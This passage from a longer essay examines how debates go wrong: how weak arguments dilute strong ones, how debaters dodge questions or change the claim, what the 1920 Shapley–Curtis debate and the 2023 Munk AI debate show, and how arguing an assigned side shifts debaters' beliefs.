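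Several people objected. One said that arguing in good faith means offering your single best argument, and conceding or at least withdrawing if it fails. Another pointed out that the one or two reasons that turn out to be wrong might matter more than the other 98. A third doubted that anyone has a hundred reasons that can't be grouped or summarized, and compared the practice to a "Gish gallop". This debating tactic, named after the creationist Duane Gish, is to make more points than the opponent has time to answer.

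The original commenter replied that a bare summary gives an opponent nothing to check. Opponents also tend to attack the weakest example they can find, so refuting it is little evidence against the rest. Another participant distinguished a chain of reasoning, which fails if one link fails, from a collection of separate clues. You might think that Alice is Bob's mother because they both have red hair, his school lists her as his mother, and ten years ago, when Bob was born, she posted a photograph from a hospital bed welcoming a baby called Bob. Finding out that Alice dyes her hair shouldn't change your mind, because the other two clues don't depend on it.

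Suppose that the hundred reasons count equally and that ten are wrong, as the commenter expected. A random list of ten will then contain at least one wrong reason about two times in three, so the commenter has little cause to change position when one fails. If all ten failed, the commenter should conclude that fewer than fifty of the hundred are probably true, because even if half were false, the chance of picking ten false ones at random would be only about 1 in 1,700. By the commenter's own standard, that would mean giving up the claim.

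One reply came close to this. Its writer thought that if the first ten reasons all fail, people will naturally wonder about the other ninety. The writer suggested presenting ten more and promising to reconsider if those also fail. Anyone unwilling to promise that, the writer said, should pick different reasons.

Offering only the best argument works well when that argument provides most of the support for a view. It works badly for the historian with twenty arguments worth 1.2 each, who would have to concede after losing one twentieth of his case. He would do better to say at the start that his view rests on many small arguments, and roughly how many would have to fail before he changed his mind. Another commenter recommended this kind of openness because it would warn others that nothing they said was likely to change the person's mind.

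### How people weigh mixed arguments

Irrelevant information often changes a reader's odds when it shouldn't, as the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found in 1981. In their experiment, described in *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), people who learned only that a student studied 3 hours a week, or 31, made confident predictions about his grades. When they also learned facts that other people had rated as completely irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions moved back towards the average. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

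Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment with 160 students. They told the participants that an average grade was about 3.0 and asked them to predict another student's grade. Participants who knew only how many hours he studied predicted grades that were on average 0.575 points away from 3.0. When participants also learned irrelevant facts, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, the difference fell to 0.315 points, so these facts removed almost half of the effect of the study hours.

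Other students expected to have to explain their judgements in a recorded interview, and for them the dilution was much worse. Their predictions were 0.62 points from the average without the irrelevant facts and 0.11 with them. Their notes show them trying hard to find a use for everything. One decided that cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and therefore of poor grades. Another thought that playing sports showed energy, and therefore predicted good grades. When the extra facts were relevant, these students made more extreme predictions than the others, so they weren't simply being cautious. Having to justify themselves made them use more information, but it didn't make them better at judging which information was useful. If experts who defend their views in public react the same way, public debate may make it harder for them to ignore irrelevant facts.

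A much older experiment by Shanteau, which Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, describe, makes it possible to compare people's answers with the correct one. There were two boxes of beads, one 70% white and 30% red, the other the reverse. Participants saw beads drawn from one box and estimated the probability that it was the mostly white one:

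| Beads seen so far | Average estimate | Correct answer, if the boxes were equally likely at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 69.3% | 84.5% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 64.0% | 84.5% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 60.6% | 84.5% |

After the first two beads, each new pair contained one white and one red, which cancel out. The estimates should have stayed the same, but they fell.

Weak evidence for a claim can reduce people's belief in it. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a post on a forum about reasoning, describes research in which people who read a weak reason to expect a public policy to succeed thought success less likely than people who read no reason. Yet others who judged the reason separately considered it supportive.

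One explanation is that people average the strengths of arguments when they should add them. (Likelihood ratios multiply, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms.) Suppose the historian with the watermark also has ten independent arguments for forgery worth 1.1 each. Together, her eleven arguments are worth about 52. A reader who takes their geometric mean instead will treat the whole case as worth about 1.4. She would have persuaded this reader far more by mentioning only the watermark.

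*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four experiments testing whether people add up the strengths of arguments or average them. In one, a fictional local politician argued for renovating a cultural centre, and participants rated the project on a five-point scale. His strong argument was that new heating and insulation would cut energy use and pollution. His weak arguments were that the centre would get an extra window, softer foyer lighting and new terrace tiles. In a second experiment, about a railway line, the strong argument was that the new route would save passengers half an hour, and the weak ones were that it would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration.

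| Arguments shown | Support for the cultural centre | Support for the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Three weak | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| One strong | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| One strong and three weak | 4.22 | 3.47 |

The weak arguments helped the cultural centre and hurt the railway. Obermaier and Koch suspected this was because the weak arguments for the cultural centre weren't very weak. Participants had rated them only 0.78 points below the strong argument, compared with 1.31 points for the railway. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, but a later experiment on health check-ups compared weak supporting arguments with moderately strong ones. Across the experiments, moderate arguments generally added to the effect of a strong one, while weak arguments reduced it.

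These experiments measured attitudes to a project after a short text, so they don't show how an expert responds to a hundred pages of argument. Hotaling and colleagues give some reason to think that long arguments are prone to dilution. They asked 19 students which of two faces a blended face resembled more, and controlled how much evidence the top and bottom halves contained. When they moved the halves apart, so that the students had to combine them more deliberately, dilution increased. Readers of a long debate also have to combine separate pieces deliberately, though arguments differ from faces in many ways.

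Psychologists disagree about what causes dilution, which affects how to prevent it. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the effect in five experiments but traced it to a different mistake. In an earlier paper from this research, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, participants estimated likelihood ratios for simple visual evidence. They judged mixed evidence accurately but overestimated strong evidence when they saw it alone, apparently because they guessed at what the missing evidence would have shown. On this account, a reader who sees only the watermark overestimates its strength, and adding weaker evidence corrects the mistake. This can't explain the bead experiment, where people's first estimate was already too low.

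Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that supposedly irrelevant facts matter because they change how well a person fits a category. A man who studies 3 hours a week and keeps plants may seem less like a typical lazy student, while details that fit the stereotype can strengthen predictions based on it. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to ordinary rules of communication, which lead people to assume that anything they are told is meant to be relevant.

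The last explanation applies particularly well to debates. An advocate chooses which arguments to include, so a sensible reader may infer from a weak one that he had nothing better. The weak argument then counts as evidence against his position, and the reader isn't making a mistake by becoming less confident in it.

Dilution affects professionals as well as students, and a fairly small change in how people answer can reduce it. In *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, Eilifsen and colleagues (2017) found that irrelevant evidence affected professional auditors' estimates of fraud risk less when the auditors answered in frequencies instead of probabilities.

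### Why a debater may not lead with the best argument

If weak arguments dilute strong ones, debaters have reason to put their best argument first and leave out most of the rest, though those who want to win also have other things to consider.

*Effective persuasion*, a paper on the theory of debate, analyses two speakers who each want an audience to believe in a different state of the world. It assumes that the speakers care about the audience's final belief in a particular way. Suppose that the audience starts out giving a speaker's claim a probability of 50%. The model makes three assumptions about how much he values changes from there:

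- Gains matter less as they accumulate, so going from 50% to 60% is worth more to him than going from 60% to 70%.
- Losses also matter less as they accumulate, so falling from 50% to 40% hurts more than falling from 40% to 30%.
- He is loss-averse, which means roughly that losing ten points hurts him more than gaining ten points pleases him.

Under these assumptions, the first speaker should present weaker arguments first. The second speaker should answer weak arguments with weak ones and strong arguments with strong ones. If both follow this advice, the opening exchanges will be about the arguments that matter least, even though both speakers know which of their arguments are strong.

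The result depends on what the speakers want. A politician who needs a majority cares much more about moving a voter from 49% to 51% than from 60% to 70%, so his preferences may not fit the model. The preferences of someone who mainly wants to find out the truth won't fit it either. An ideal listener who hears the same arguments in a different order reaches the same final opinion, because multiplying the same ratios in any order gives the same product. In practice, order matters a great deal. Readers give up partway through and debates can stop unfinished, as Hanson and Yudkowsky's did, so a debater who saves his best argument for last may never get to use it.

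A speaker may also leave out his strongest argument because he fears that the audience won't accept it. Dickson, Hafer and Landa examine how the rules of a debate and the audience's information affect speakers' willingness to share their arguments. In some settings, but not all, a listener who finds an argument unconvincing can infer that she should move away from the speaker's position. When an unconvincing argument counts against the speaker, he has a reason to keep quiet unless he is fairly sure it will succeed. This could be a particular problem for experts, whose best evidence may be technical. If the audience knows nothing about paper, the historian might discuss the queen's handwriting instead of the dating of watermarks.

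### The cost of answering weak arguments

It usually takes longer to refute a weak argument than to make one. The second historian can write in one sentence that scholars have misdated other watermarks from the same mill. To answer him, the first historian may have to find out which watermarks he means, check the records, and explain why those mistakes don't affect her case.

Competitive debating shows how much time weak arguments can take up, because speeches have fixed lengths. The Thoughtful Gamer's *Games Outside of Games* (2019) describes American policy debate, in which two teams argue about a proposed policy. Main speeches last 8 minutes and rebuttals last 5. In the middle of the debate, the team opposing the policy gives a main speech and a rebuttal in a row, so it can talk for 13 minutes before the other side has 5 minutes to reply. Suppose that stating a weak argument takes 15 seconds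 and answering it takes 45. The opposing team could state 52 arguments in its 13 minutes, and the other side could answer only 6 of them.

Few teams would gain much from going that far, because their own time is limited too. The Thoughtful Gamer treats arguments and time as competing resources, since each added argument leaves less time to develop the rest. In *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)*, an article about another contest format, the debate coach Schurevich complains about speakers who begin by announcing six responses. He expects most of the six to waste time because the speaker will barely explain them.

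Written debates have no such time limit, so a writer can add weak arguments without giving up space for strong ones. The opponent then has to research the answers, and readers have to get through them. If the opponent leaves some points unanswered, she may seem to have conceded them, but if she answers everything, her own best argument will be hard to find.

The first historian can use the likelihood ratios to decide where to spend her time. Refuting all ten arguments with ratios of 1.1 would improve her odds by a factor of 2.6. The second historian would improve his by a factor of 20 if he could show that the watermark's date was wrong. On a logarithmic scale, even a one-in-three chance of doing so would be worth slightly more than being certain to refute all ten small arguments. The first historian can therefore accept the small arguments as a group, explain why they add up to so little,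 and go back to defending the watermark. But this works only if her readers agree that the group is worth so little, and an opponent who disagrees will probably accuse her of dodging his points.

### Which arguments win over an audience

Some evidence suggests that audiences respond to the content of arguments as well as to how speakers present them. In *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues studied 118 Intelligence Squared U.S. debates, in which invited experts argued for or against a motion in front of a live audience. The audience voted before and after each debate, and the side that gained the most votes won.

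Wang and colleagues used software to divide each transcript into topics, about 14 per debate, and to measure many features of the speakers' language, such as how often they asked questions, cited numbers, used formal words or said "we". Their model then classified each topic as strong or weak for each side. The data didn't include labels for topic strength, so the model inferred the classifications that, combined with the language features, best explained who had won. In a debate about abolishing the death penalty, for example, it classified the execution of innocent people as a strong topic for the abolitionists.

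They tested the model by leaving out one debate at a time, training it on the other 117, and using it to predict the winner of the missing one. The side supporting the motion won 60.2% of the debates, so always picking that side would have been right 71 times out of 118. A model that used only the features of language was right 78 times, or 66.1%. Adding the estimated strength of topics raised this to 87, or 73.7%. The improvement of nine debates was statistically significant but small.

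In a separate check, three people read the arguments from 20 of the debates and rated the topics without knowing who had won. On average, they considered 44.4% of the topics strong for the winning side and 30.1% strong for the losing side. The model had also found more strong topics for the winners, but it had inferred strength partly from style, and the two are hard to separate using its predictions alone. The human ratings therefore provide helpful additional evidence.

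But "strong" here means persuasive. The study doesn't independently measure which side was right, and no such measure could fully settle a question like whether to abolish the death penalty, which depends partly on values. If a false statistic reliably won votes, the model would classify its topic as strong. The model also assumes that the effects of arguments add up over a debate, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one very strong or very weak argument could decide the result. The model therefore can't show whether audiences give one excellent argument enough weight against ten poor ones.

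The raters also often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.32, even counting only the topics they had found coherent enough to judge. About a third of the topics were also strong for both sides in the model. For example, both sides made a good point about resettlement in a debate on admitting Syrian refugees to the United States. One side described how quickly resettled families had found work, while the other pointed out that resettling a family there cost about 13 times as much as doing so closer to its home. The raters had no side to defend, so opponents who try to rank each other's arguments will probably agree even less.

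## Scope and changing the subject

Two debaters can each know which of their arguments is strongest and still never answer each other, because those arguments may address different questions. When the scope is wide enough to include anything that bears on the claim, each debater can easily make a good case about a different part of it, and a reader can finish both cases without seeing either tested.

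### A game with two questions

Suppose two scholars dispute whether the owners of a nineteenth-century cargo ship sank it on purpose. Both the state of the wreck and whether the owners stood to gain are relevant. Nora, a marine archaeologist, thinks the owners did it. Her best evidence is that someone had opened the ship's sea valves, which has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of her claim. Len, an economic historian, thinks it was an accident. His best evidence is that the owners had let most of their insurance lapse a month earlier, which has a likelihood ratio of 10 against her claim.

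Each also knows something about the other's question. Len knows that the lifeboats never left the deck. This is surprising if the crew expected the ship to sink, so it counts 5 to 1 against the claim. Nora knows that the owners had fallen behind on a loan, which counts 1.25 to 1 in favour.

Assume that the four pieces of evidence are independent, that a reader starts with even odds, and that each scholar has room to discuss only one question. The reader should then give a deliberate sinking these probabilities:

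| | Len writes about the wreck | Len writes about the money |
|---|---|---|
| Nora writes about the wreck | 67% | 50% |
| Nora writes about the money | 20% | 11% |

Nora wants the probability to be high. Writing about the wreck gives her 67% instead of 20% if Len also writes about the wreck, and 50% instead of 11% if he writes about the money, so she should choose the wreck whatever he does. Len wants it to be low, and by the same reasoning he should always choose the money. The reader therefore ends at 50%, having heard only one side on each question.

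All four pieces of evidence together would give odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. The reader's estimate is thirty percentage points too high, even though both scholars used their best evidence and wrote nothing false or irrelevant. Len never discussed the wreck and Nora never discussed the money, so each can truthfully complain about the other's omission.

Suppose an editor makes both of them write about the wreck. The reader hears both sides on that question but ends at 67%, which is even further from 20%. If the editor chooses the money instead, the reader ends at 11%, which is much closer. Fixing the question gives the reader a fuller picture of it, but whoever picks the question has a lot of influence over who wins. The reader reaches 20% only if the editor makes both scholars write about each question in turn.

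This result depends on limited space. With unlimited room and a patient reader, Len would mention the lifeboats too, because they can only help him. Long written debates have plenty of room, but their authors still have limited time and their readers limited patience. An expert also usually needs longer to say something useful outside his own field.

### Election campaigns

Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in elections. William Riker examined the 1787–88 campaign over ratifying the US Constitution and proposed two principles. According to his dominance principle, when one side is winning the argument on an issue, it keeps talking about that issue and the other side drops it. According to his dispersion principle, when neither side is winning, both drop the issue. Together, the principles imply that opponents will rarely argue about the same issue for long. Egorov's *Single-Issue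 Campaigns and Multidimensional Politics* (2015) opens with a passage in which Riker contrasts campaigns with school debates and court cases. In a campaign "there is no judge", so each side decides for itself what is relevant.

A related theory, issue ownership, holds that voters trust each party more on certain issues. American voters have tended to trust Democrats on health care and Social Security, and Republicans on crime, defence and taxes. Candidates should therefore talk about the issues their own party owns and avoid the others.

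Candidates seem to do this much less than the theory suggests. *Avoidance or Engagement?* (Sigelman and Buell, 2004) compared what the two main parties' presidential candidates and spokespeople talked about in the elections from 1960 to 2000, and found that the two sides usually emphasised very similar issues.

An advertisement or speech can cover only a limited number of issues, which might have hidden some of the candidates' preferences. Druckman, Hennessy and colleagues (2009), in *Issue Engagement on Congressional Candidate Websites (2002-2006)*, therefore looked at 736 campaign websites, where candidates can discuss as many issues as they like. Candidates still engaged their opponents on only a few issues, mainly ones that the public considered important, and showed only small signs of avoiding issues that offered them little advantage.

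Minozzi (2012), in *Conditions for Dialogue and Dominance in Political Campaigns*, argues that both motives matter but depend on each other. If few voters care about an issue, a candidate can safely leave it to the opponent who owns it. If many voters care and the race is close, staying silent may hurt the candidate more than discussing a weak subject. Minozzi tested this on television advertising in 245 races for the US House of Representatives, and concluded that earlier studies had missed the effect of ownership because they ignored these conditions. If experts behave similarly, they will find it harder to avoid a question that every reader considers central than an equally important one that only specialists know about.

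These studies measure whether opponents discuss the same topic, but opponents can do that without answering each other. Minozzi's score for an issue runs from 0, when only one candidate mentions it, to 100, when both give it the same share of their advertising. If one candidate gives it 20% and the other 60%, the score is 50. Two candidates who both spend 30% of their advertising on the economy would score 100 even if one talked only about jobs and the other only about government debt. Nora's and Len's articles would also score 100 if someone classified both under "causes of the sinking".

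Egorov uses a mathematical model to ask whether voters would benefit from a rule that fixed which issue candidates campaign on. In the model, two candidates differ in their competence on the economy and on foreign policy, and each can campaign on only one of these. If both choose the same issue, they check each other's claims and voters learn how good each is on it. If they choose different issues, voters may learn nothing reliable from either.

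A rule that imposes one issue on both candidates usually leaves voters worse off than letting the candidates choose. Compared with picking a winner at random, an imposed issue achieves half of the improvement that fully informed voters would get. Free choice achieves between 56% and 75% of that improvement in the outcomes on which Egorov focuses, if the second candidate can choose after seeing the first candidate's choice. Voters also learn from the choice itself, because a candidate who chooses the economy is probably better at economics than at foreign policy. The main exception is a single debate for which both candidates prepare without knowing each other's plans. Imposing an issue then helps if voters would learn the candidates' competence less than a third of the time when the candidates discuss different issues.

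The voters in Egorov's model are judging people, so these percentages don't apply to a dispute about a shipwreck, but some of the reasoning does. A reader who notices that Nora has avoided discussing the money can infer that she thinks her case is weaker there, but not how much weaker. The model also helps explain why people get away with avoiding questions. Voters should think much less of a candidate who dodges a question to say something trivial, but only a little less of one who uses the time to make an important point.

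### Why listeners miss a change of subject

Listeners can draw conclusions from a dodge only if they notice it. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, advised people to answer the question they wished someone had asked. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four experiments on when this works.

In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. The moderator asked one of the speakers about either universal health care or illegal drug use, and the speaker gave the same answer about health care in both versions. Viewers then had to pick the moderator's question from four options. 85% got it right when the question was about health care, but only 45% did when it was about drugs, and 40% of those who heard the drug question thought the moderator had asked about health care. The answer was clear enough on its own that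 94% of 48 other people, who read it without watching the debate, matched it to health care.

Rogers and Norton also gave viewers different instructions. When the speaker dodged the question about drugs, 39% of viewers given no particular instruction remembered the question. The figure was 25% among those told to consider how much they liked the speakers, and 69% among those told to check whether the speakers answered the questions. People may miss dodges because they are normally busy forming an impression of the speaker.

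A small change of subject cost the speaker very little. In the second experiment, 243 people listened to a recording of the debate and rated how much they liked and trusted the speaker, and how honest and capable he seemed:

| Question asked | Remembered the question | Average rating of the speaker, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Health care, which he answered | 82% | 3.46 |
| Illegal drugs | 54% | 3.28 |
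| The war on terror | 70% | 2.75 |

The difference between the first two ratings could have been due to chance, so only the switch from terrorism to health care clearly hurt him.

The third experiment added a version in which the speaker answered the right question but filled his answer with pauses and "um"s. His average rating was 2.78, compared with 3.24 when he fluently answered the wrong question. A debater who knows his own subject better than his opponent's may therefore make a better impression by changing the subject, even if he has something useful to say about the original question.

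In the last experiment, Rogers and Norton kept the text of the question on the screen while the speaker answered. The share of viewers who remembered the dodged question rose from 39% to 88%. Rogers and Norton warn that showing a vague label such as "the economy" could make dodging easier, because many answers would seem to fit.

These were ordinary people watching short clips, and specialists reading a written debate might do better. Readers can also go back and check what someone asked. But few will do this often in a debate of several hundred pages, and a writer can help by quoting the challenge in full above his reply.

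Dodging may be easy, but it may not be the best way to win. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), Zhang, Kumar and colleagues studied 108 debates from Intelligence Squared, the series Wang and colleagues also used. They looked for words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. They found about ten per debate, and the winning side took up more of its opponents' words than the losing side did.

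A side that took up its opponents' word could be agreeing with their point, attacking it or using the word about something else. Three people, including one of the researchers, informally checked a sample of 50 cases. They judged that opponents had challenged the point in 26 and supported it in 7. Another 4 were unclear, and in the other 13 they didn't think the two sides were discussing a common point. A statistical model that used these and similar patterns picked the winner about 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

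The result suggests that the two-question game may exaggerate the reward for staying on one's own question. If an audience treats unanswered evidence as conceded, Nora may do better by discussing the insurance. But the result doesn't show that engaging with opponents causes a team to win, since a team with a better case may find it easier to challenge the other side. A moderator and a preset motion also kept these speakers from straying far from the topic.

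### When the claim itself changes

Nora and Len discuss different questions, but they disagree about the same claim. A speaker can also change the claim. For example, a speaker may make a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when challenged, and return to the bold one after the challenger has gone. In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this tactic after the motte-and-bailey castle, in which people lived in a pleasant but weakly defended courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a tower on a mound (the motte) when attacked.

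For example, a nutritionist might write that sugar causes most chronic disease. When a colleague asks for evidence, she replies that surely nobody denies that too much sugar is bad for you. A month later, she repeats her original claim. A rule confining her to the effects of sugar wouldn't help, because she never left that subject. Her colleague would do better to quote the original claim and ask whether she still believes it.

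Opponents can also use one name for several claims even when neither side retreats. This happened at the Munk Debates in Toronto in June 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it.

LeCun suggested that there was no existential threat because people would solve the safety problems. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve those problems. These positions partly answer different questions. An engineer may believe that a dam will kill thousands of people if nobody maintains it, and also that it is safe because somebody will. Whether she should call it a threat depends on whether she assumes it will be maintained.

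The motion also didn't specify when the threat would arrive or what kind of AI would cause it, yet the speakers spent time on both. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away, partly because of progress in language models. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive equally soon, but by other methods. Mitchell didn't expect dangerous AI in the foreseeable future. She also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. That could be true even if the motion was true, and so could many of the speakers' claims about government policy.

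Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, recommends that opponents agree on exactly what they are arguing about and what their terms mean. For the Munk debate, this might have produced a motion such as "If governments adopt no new safety rules, AI has at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100". Mitchell and LeCun could both have rejected this motion, but they would have had to explain whether they expected slow progress, good engineering or something else to keep the risk below 5%.

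### The size of the universe

On 26 April 1920, the astronomers Harlow Shapley and Heber Curtis debated "The Scale of the Universe" at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, and each did best on the question he cared about most. The topic covered both the size of the Milky Way and the nature of the spiral nebulae, which some astronomers thought were nearby clouds of gas and others thought were separate galaxies.

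Shapley had used the distances of star clusters to estimate that the Milky Way was about 300,000 light-years across, with the sun far from its centre. He spent nearly all his talk on this and related basics, and said little about the spirals. Curtis disputed Shapley's distances and thought the Milky Way was about a tenth as large, with the sun near the middle. But he had studied the spirals for years, and he spent much of his talk arguing that they were galaxies like our own. The two men responded to each other in more detail in papers they published in 1921, although Shapley still wrote much less about the spirals than about the Milky Way.

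Moving between the questions was partly legitimate, because the answer to one affected the other. If the Milky Way was as large as Shapley thought, and the spirals were galaxies of similar size, the spirals had to be extremely far away to look so small. The exploding stars seen in them would then have to be implausibly bright. A smaller Milky Way made it easier to believe Curtis's view that the spirals were galaxies.

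New observations settled both questions. In 1923 Edwin Hubble found a Cepheid in the Andromeda nebula. Cepheids are pulsating stars whose true brightness astronomers can work out from the length of their pulse. Hubble estimated that this one was roughly 900,000 light-years away, far outside even Shapley's Milky Way. Curtis was therefore right about the spirals, though Hubble had proved it with a method that Shapley used and Curtis distrusted. Shapley was right that the sun is far from the centre of the Milky Way. In 1930 Robert Trumpler showed that dust between the stars makes them look dimmer, and so further away, than they are. Astronomers now usually put the Milky Way's diameter at around 100,000 light-years, about a third of Shapley's estimate and three times Curtis's.

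A narrower debate in 1920 might not have helped. If the organisers had made both men discuss only the spirals, Shapley could have cited Adriaan van Maanen, who believed he had measured the spirals rotating. At the distances Curtis proposed, the rotation would have been impossibly fast. Curtis wrote that astronomers would have to abandon his theory if later work confirmed these measurements. The measurements turned out to be wrong, but no argument on the night could have established that. Curtis's statement was still useful because other astronomers then knew what to check.

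### Rules of relevance

Philosophers who study argument have tried to say when a change of subject breaks the rules. The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst proposed ten rules for discussions that aim to resolve a disagreement on its merits. Three of them concern scope:

- People may attack only a position that the other side has actually taken.
- They may defend a position only with arguments that are relevant to it.
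- Anyone who takes a position must defend it when asked.

Before arguing, the parties in their scheme should also establish what they disagree about and what they already accept. The speakers at the Munk debate mostly skipped this step. The nutritionist breaks the third rule because she responds to a challenge by defending a different claim.

The rule about relevance is less helpful in the two-question game. The valves and the insurance are both relevant to whether the owners sank the ship, so Nora and Len can follow the rule and still ignore each other. The duty to defend a position is more useful because Len can ask Nora how she explains the lapsed insurance, though he has to ask, and someone has to notice if she doesn't answer.

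The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton argued that relevance depends on the purpose of a conversation and the stage it has reached. The price of a painting matters when two people are negotiating a sale, but it may not help them work out who painted it. Walton suggested testing a remark by extending the line of argument to see whether it could reach the issue that the parties set out to resolve. The test is fair but hard to apply halfway through an argument, when the speaker may see a connection that the listener doesn't. The listener can then ask the speaker to explain it.

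### When the subject should change

Suppose Nora describes the open valves and Len answers that the owners had nothing to gain. His answer is relevant, even if Nora accuses him of changing the subject, because if the owners had no motive, a careless or angry sailor is more likely to have opened the valves. If an editor allowed the two scholars to discuss only the wreck, Len couldn't make this point, and readers would probably give the valves too much weight.

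How Len changes the subject matters. He could say that he has no other explanation for the valves, that they raise his estimate somewhat, and that the insurance outweighs them. Nora would then know that he had accepted part of her argument and that she should discuss the insurance to change his mind. If he just starts writing about insurance, she can't tell whether he has a reply about the valves. Hanson was in a similar position to Nora's when he asked about architecture and Yudkowsky turned to the nature of minds.

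Narrowing the debate to one question can also leave out something that matters to one of the parties. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagines that Alice opposes gun control, Bob supports it, and both would change their minds if they were wrong about its effect on crime. They can then look only at the evidence on crime. But he adds that Alice might still oppose gun control if it reduced crime only slightly and greatly increased the risk of authoritarian government. Evidence of a small reduction in crime would then not settle their disagreement, and a rule against discussing anything else would hide the reason. People who disagree about AI risk have had similar trouble, because the narrow questions they could check in the near term explained little of their disagreement.

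It therefore seems better to fix the question for one part of a debate than for all of it. Nora and Len could list the questions each considers important, discuss them one at a time, and add any they find they have missed. Both would have to write about every question, including those where their own case was weak. This takes much longer than publishing two separate cases, and with a dozen questions they might never finish. Some debate formats save time by following a single disputed sub-claim at each stage, so it is very important to choose the right one.

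The discussion would also have to stay clear enough for readers to follow. In an article for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2014), a researcher who studied advertisements from the 2000 and 2004 US presidential campaigns reports that candidates who discuss the same issue are as likely to harm voters as to help them. People with little interest in politics seem to get confused when they hear both candidates on one issue, and false claims mislead them more easily than they mislead people who follow politics closely. Short advertisements are a poor substitute for a real exchange, but hearing both sides in them didn't reliably help these voters.

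## What arguing does to the people who argue

Ranking the arguments and fixing the question will help only if debaters can still judge an argument fairly once they have taken a side. There is good evidence that taking a side makes this harder. Having to argue for a position tends to make people believe it more strongly, an effect called self-persuasion. Once they have defended it in public, they also have reasons not to give it up.

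Self-persuasion is hard to study in experts because they choose their sides. If an economist who campaigns for a higher minimum wage is unusually sure of its benefits, campaigning may have made her surer, or she may have started campaigning because she was already sure. Competitive debating avoids this problem because the organisers assign the sides at random.

### Sides drawn at random

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. Most were students, and on average they had been debating for more than two years. The debates covered 19 motions, such as whether to regret the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. After learning the motion and their side, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without research, then debated for about an hour.

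The researchers measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability of a statement that would help one side if it was true. For freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the EU's border-free area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.
- **Confidence in the case.** Debaters gave the probability that teams supporting the motion would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms. Leaving out their own room meant that they were judging the case and not their own skill.
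- **Donations.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause favoured one side of the motion.

For the first two, debaters could win a cash prize, and accurate answers improved their chances. Someone who gave a statement a probability r won with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the statement was true and 1 − r² if it was false. A debater who exaggerated in favour of her own side would therefore reduce her chance of winning. For example, if she thought a statement was 70% likely, she had a 79% chance of the prize by answering 70%, but only 75% by answering 90%.

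Before they knew the motions, the people who would later support them and the people who would oppose them had the same factual beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues then found these gaps, where a positive number means that each group leaned towards its own side:

| | After preparing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence, all four competitions | 5.9 points | Measured online only |
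| Confidence, online competitions | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

All of these gaps except the first one for donations were too large to be due to chance. Preparing an arbitrary case for fifteen minutes was enough to make the two groups diverge, and an hour of hearing the other side didn't bring them back together. The changes between the two columns could all be due to chance. The experiment might have missed a modest narrowing, since it had only a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap. On the second day of the online competitions, the factual gap was still about 80% as large as it was straight after the debates.

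The debaters did take in arguments from the other side. At the online competitions, they could think of 2.8 opposing arguments on average before a debate and 3.5 after it. Debating also seems to have reduced political disagreement about the facts. Beforehand, people whose politics matched the motion gave the facts that supported it probabilities 4.6 points higher than other people did. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points, although both estimates are imprecise. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that political differences shrank because many people were arguing against their own politics, while debating kept reinforcing the roles they had been given. Experts usually argue for a view they already hold, so a debate may reinforce both their role and their prior opinion.

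The effect is real but fairly small. For someone near 50%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 would produce the same 7-point gap. The correct ratio is 1, because a random draw is no evidence about the motion. Fifteen minutes of self-persuasion couldn't produce a disagreement as large as the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky, but nobody has measured the effect of defending a theory for twenty years.

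Laboratory studies have generally found larger effects. Across the three measures, the average effect at the competitions was about 21% of the average in seven earlier studies, though journals may have favoured studies with striking results. One of the seven, by Babcock and colleagues in 1995, asked pairs of people to negotiate over a fictional lawsuit. Opponents disagreed more about a fair settlement if they had learned their roles before reading the case than if they had learned them afterwards. A later replication found an effect about half as large. If this applies to experts, they would disagree more if they had joined a camp before reading most of the evidence.

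Debaters with more years of experience than the median showed a factual gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but their confidence was just as biased. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to remove it either. The adjudicators at the online competitions, themselves experienced debaters, predicted a confidence gap of 7.7 points, and the actual gap before the debates was 7.2.

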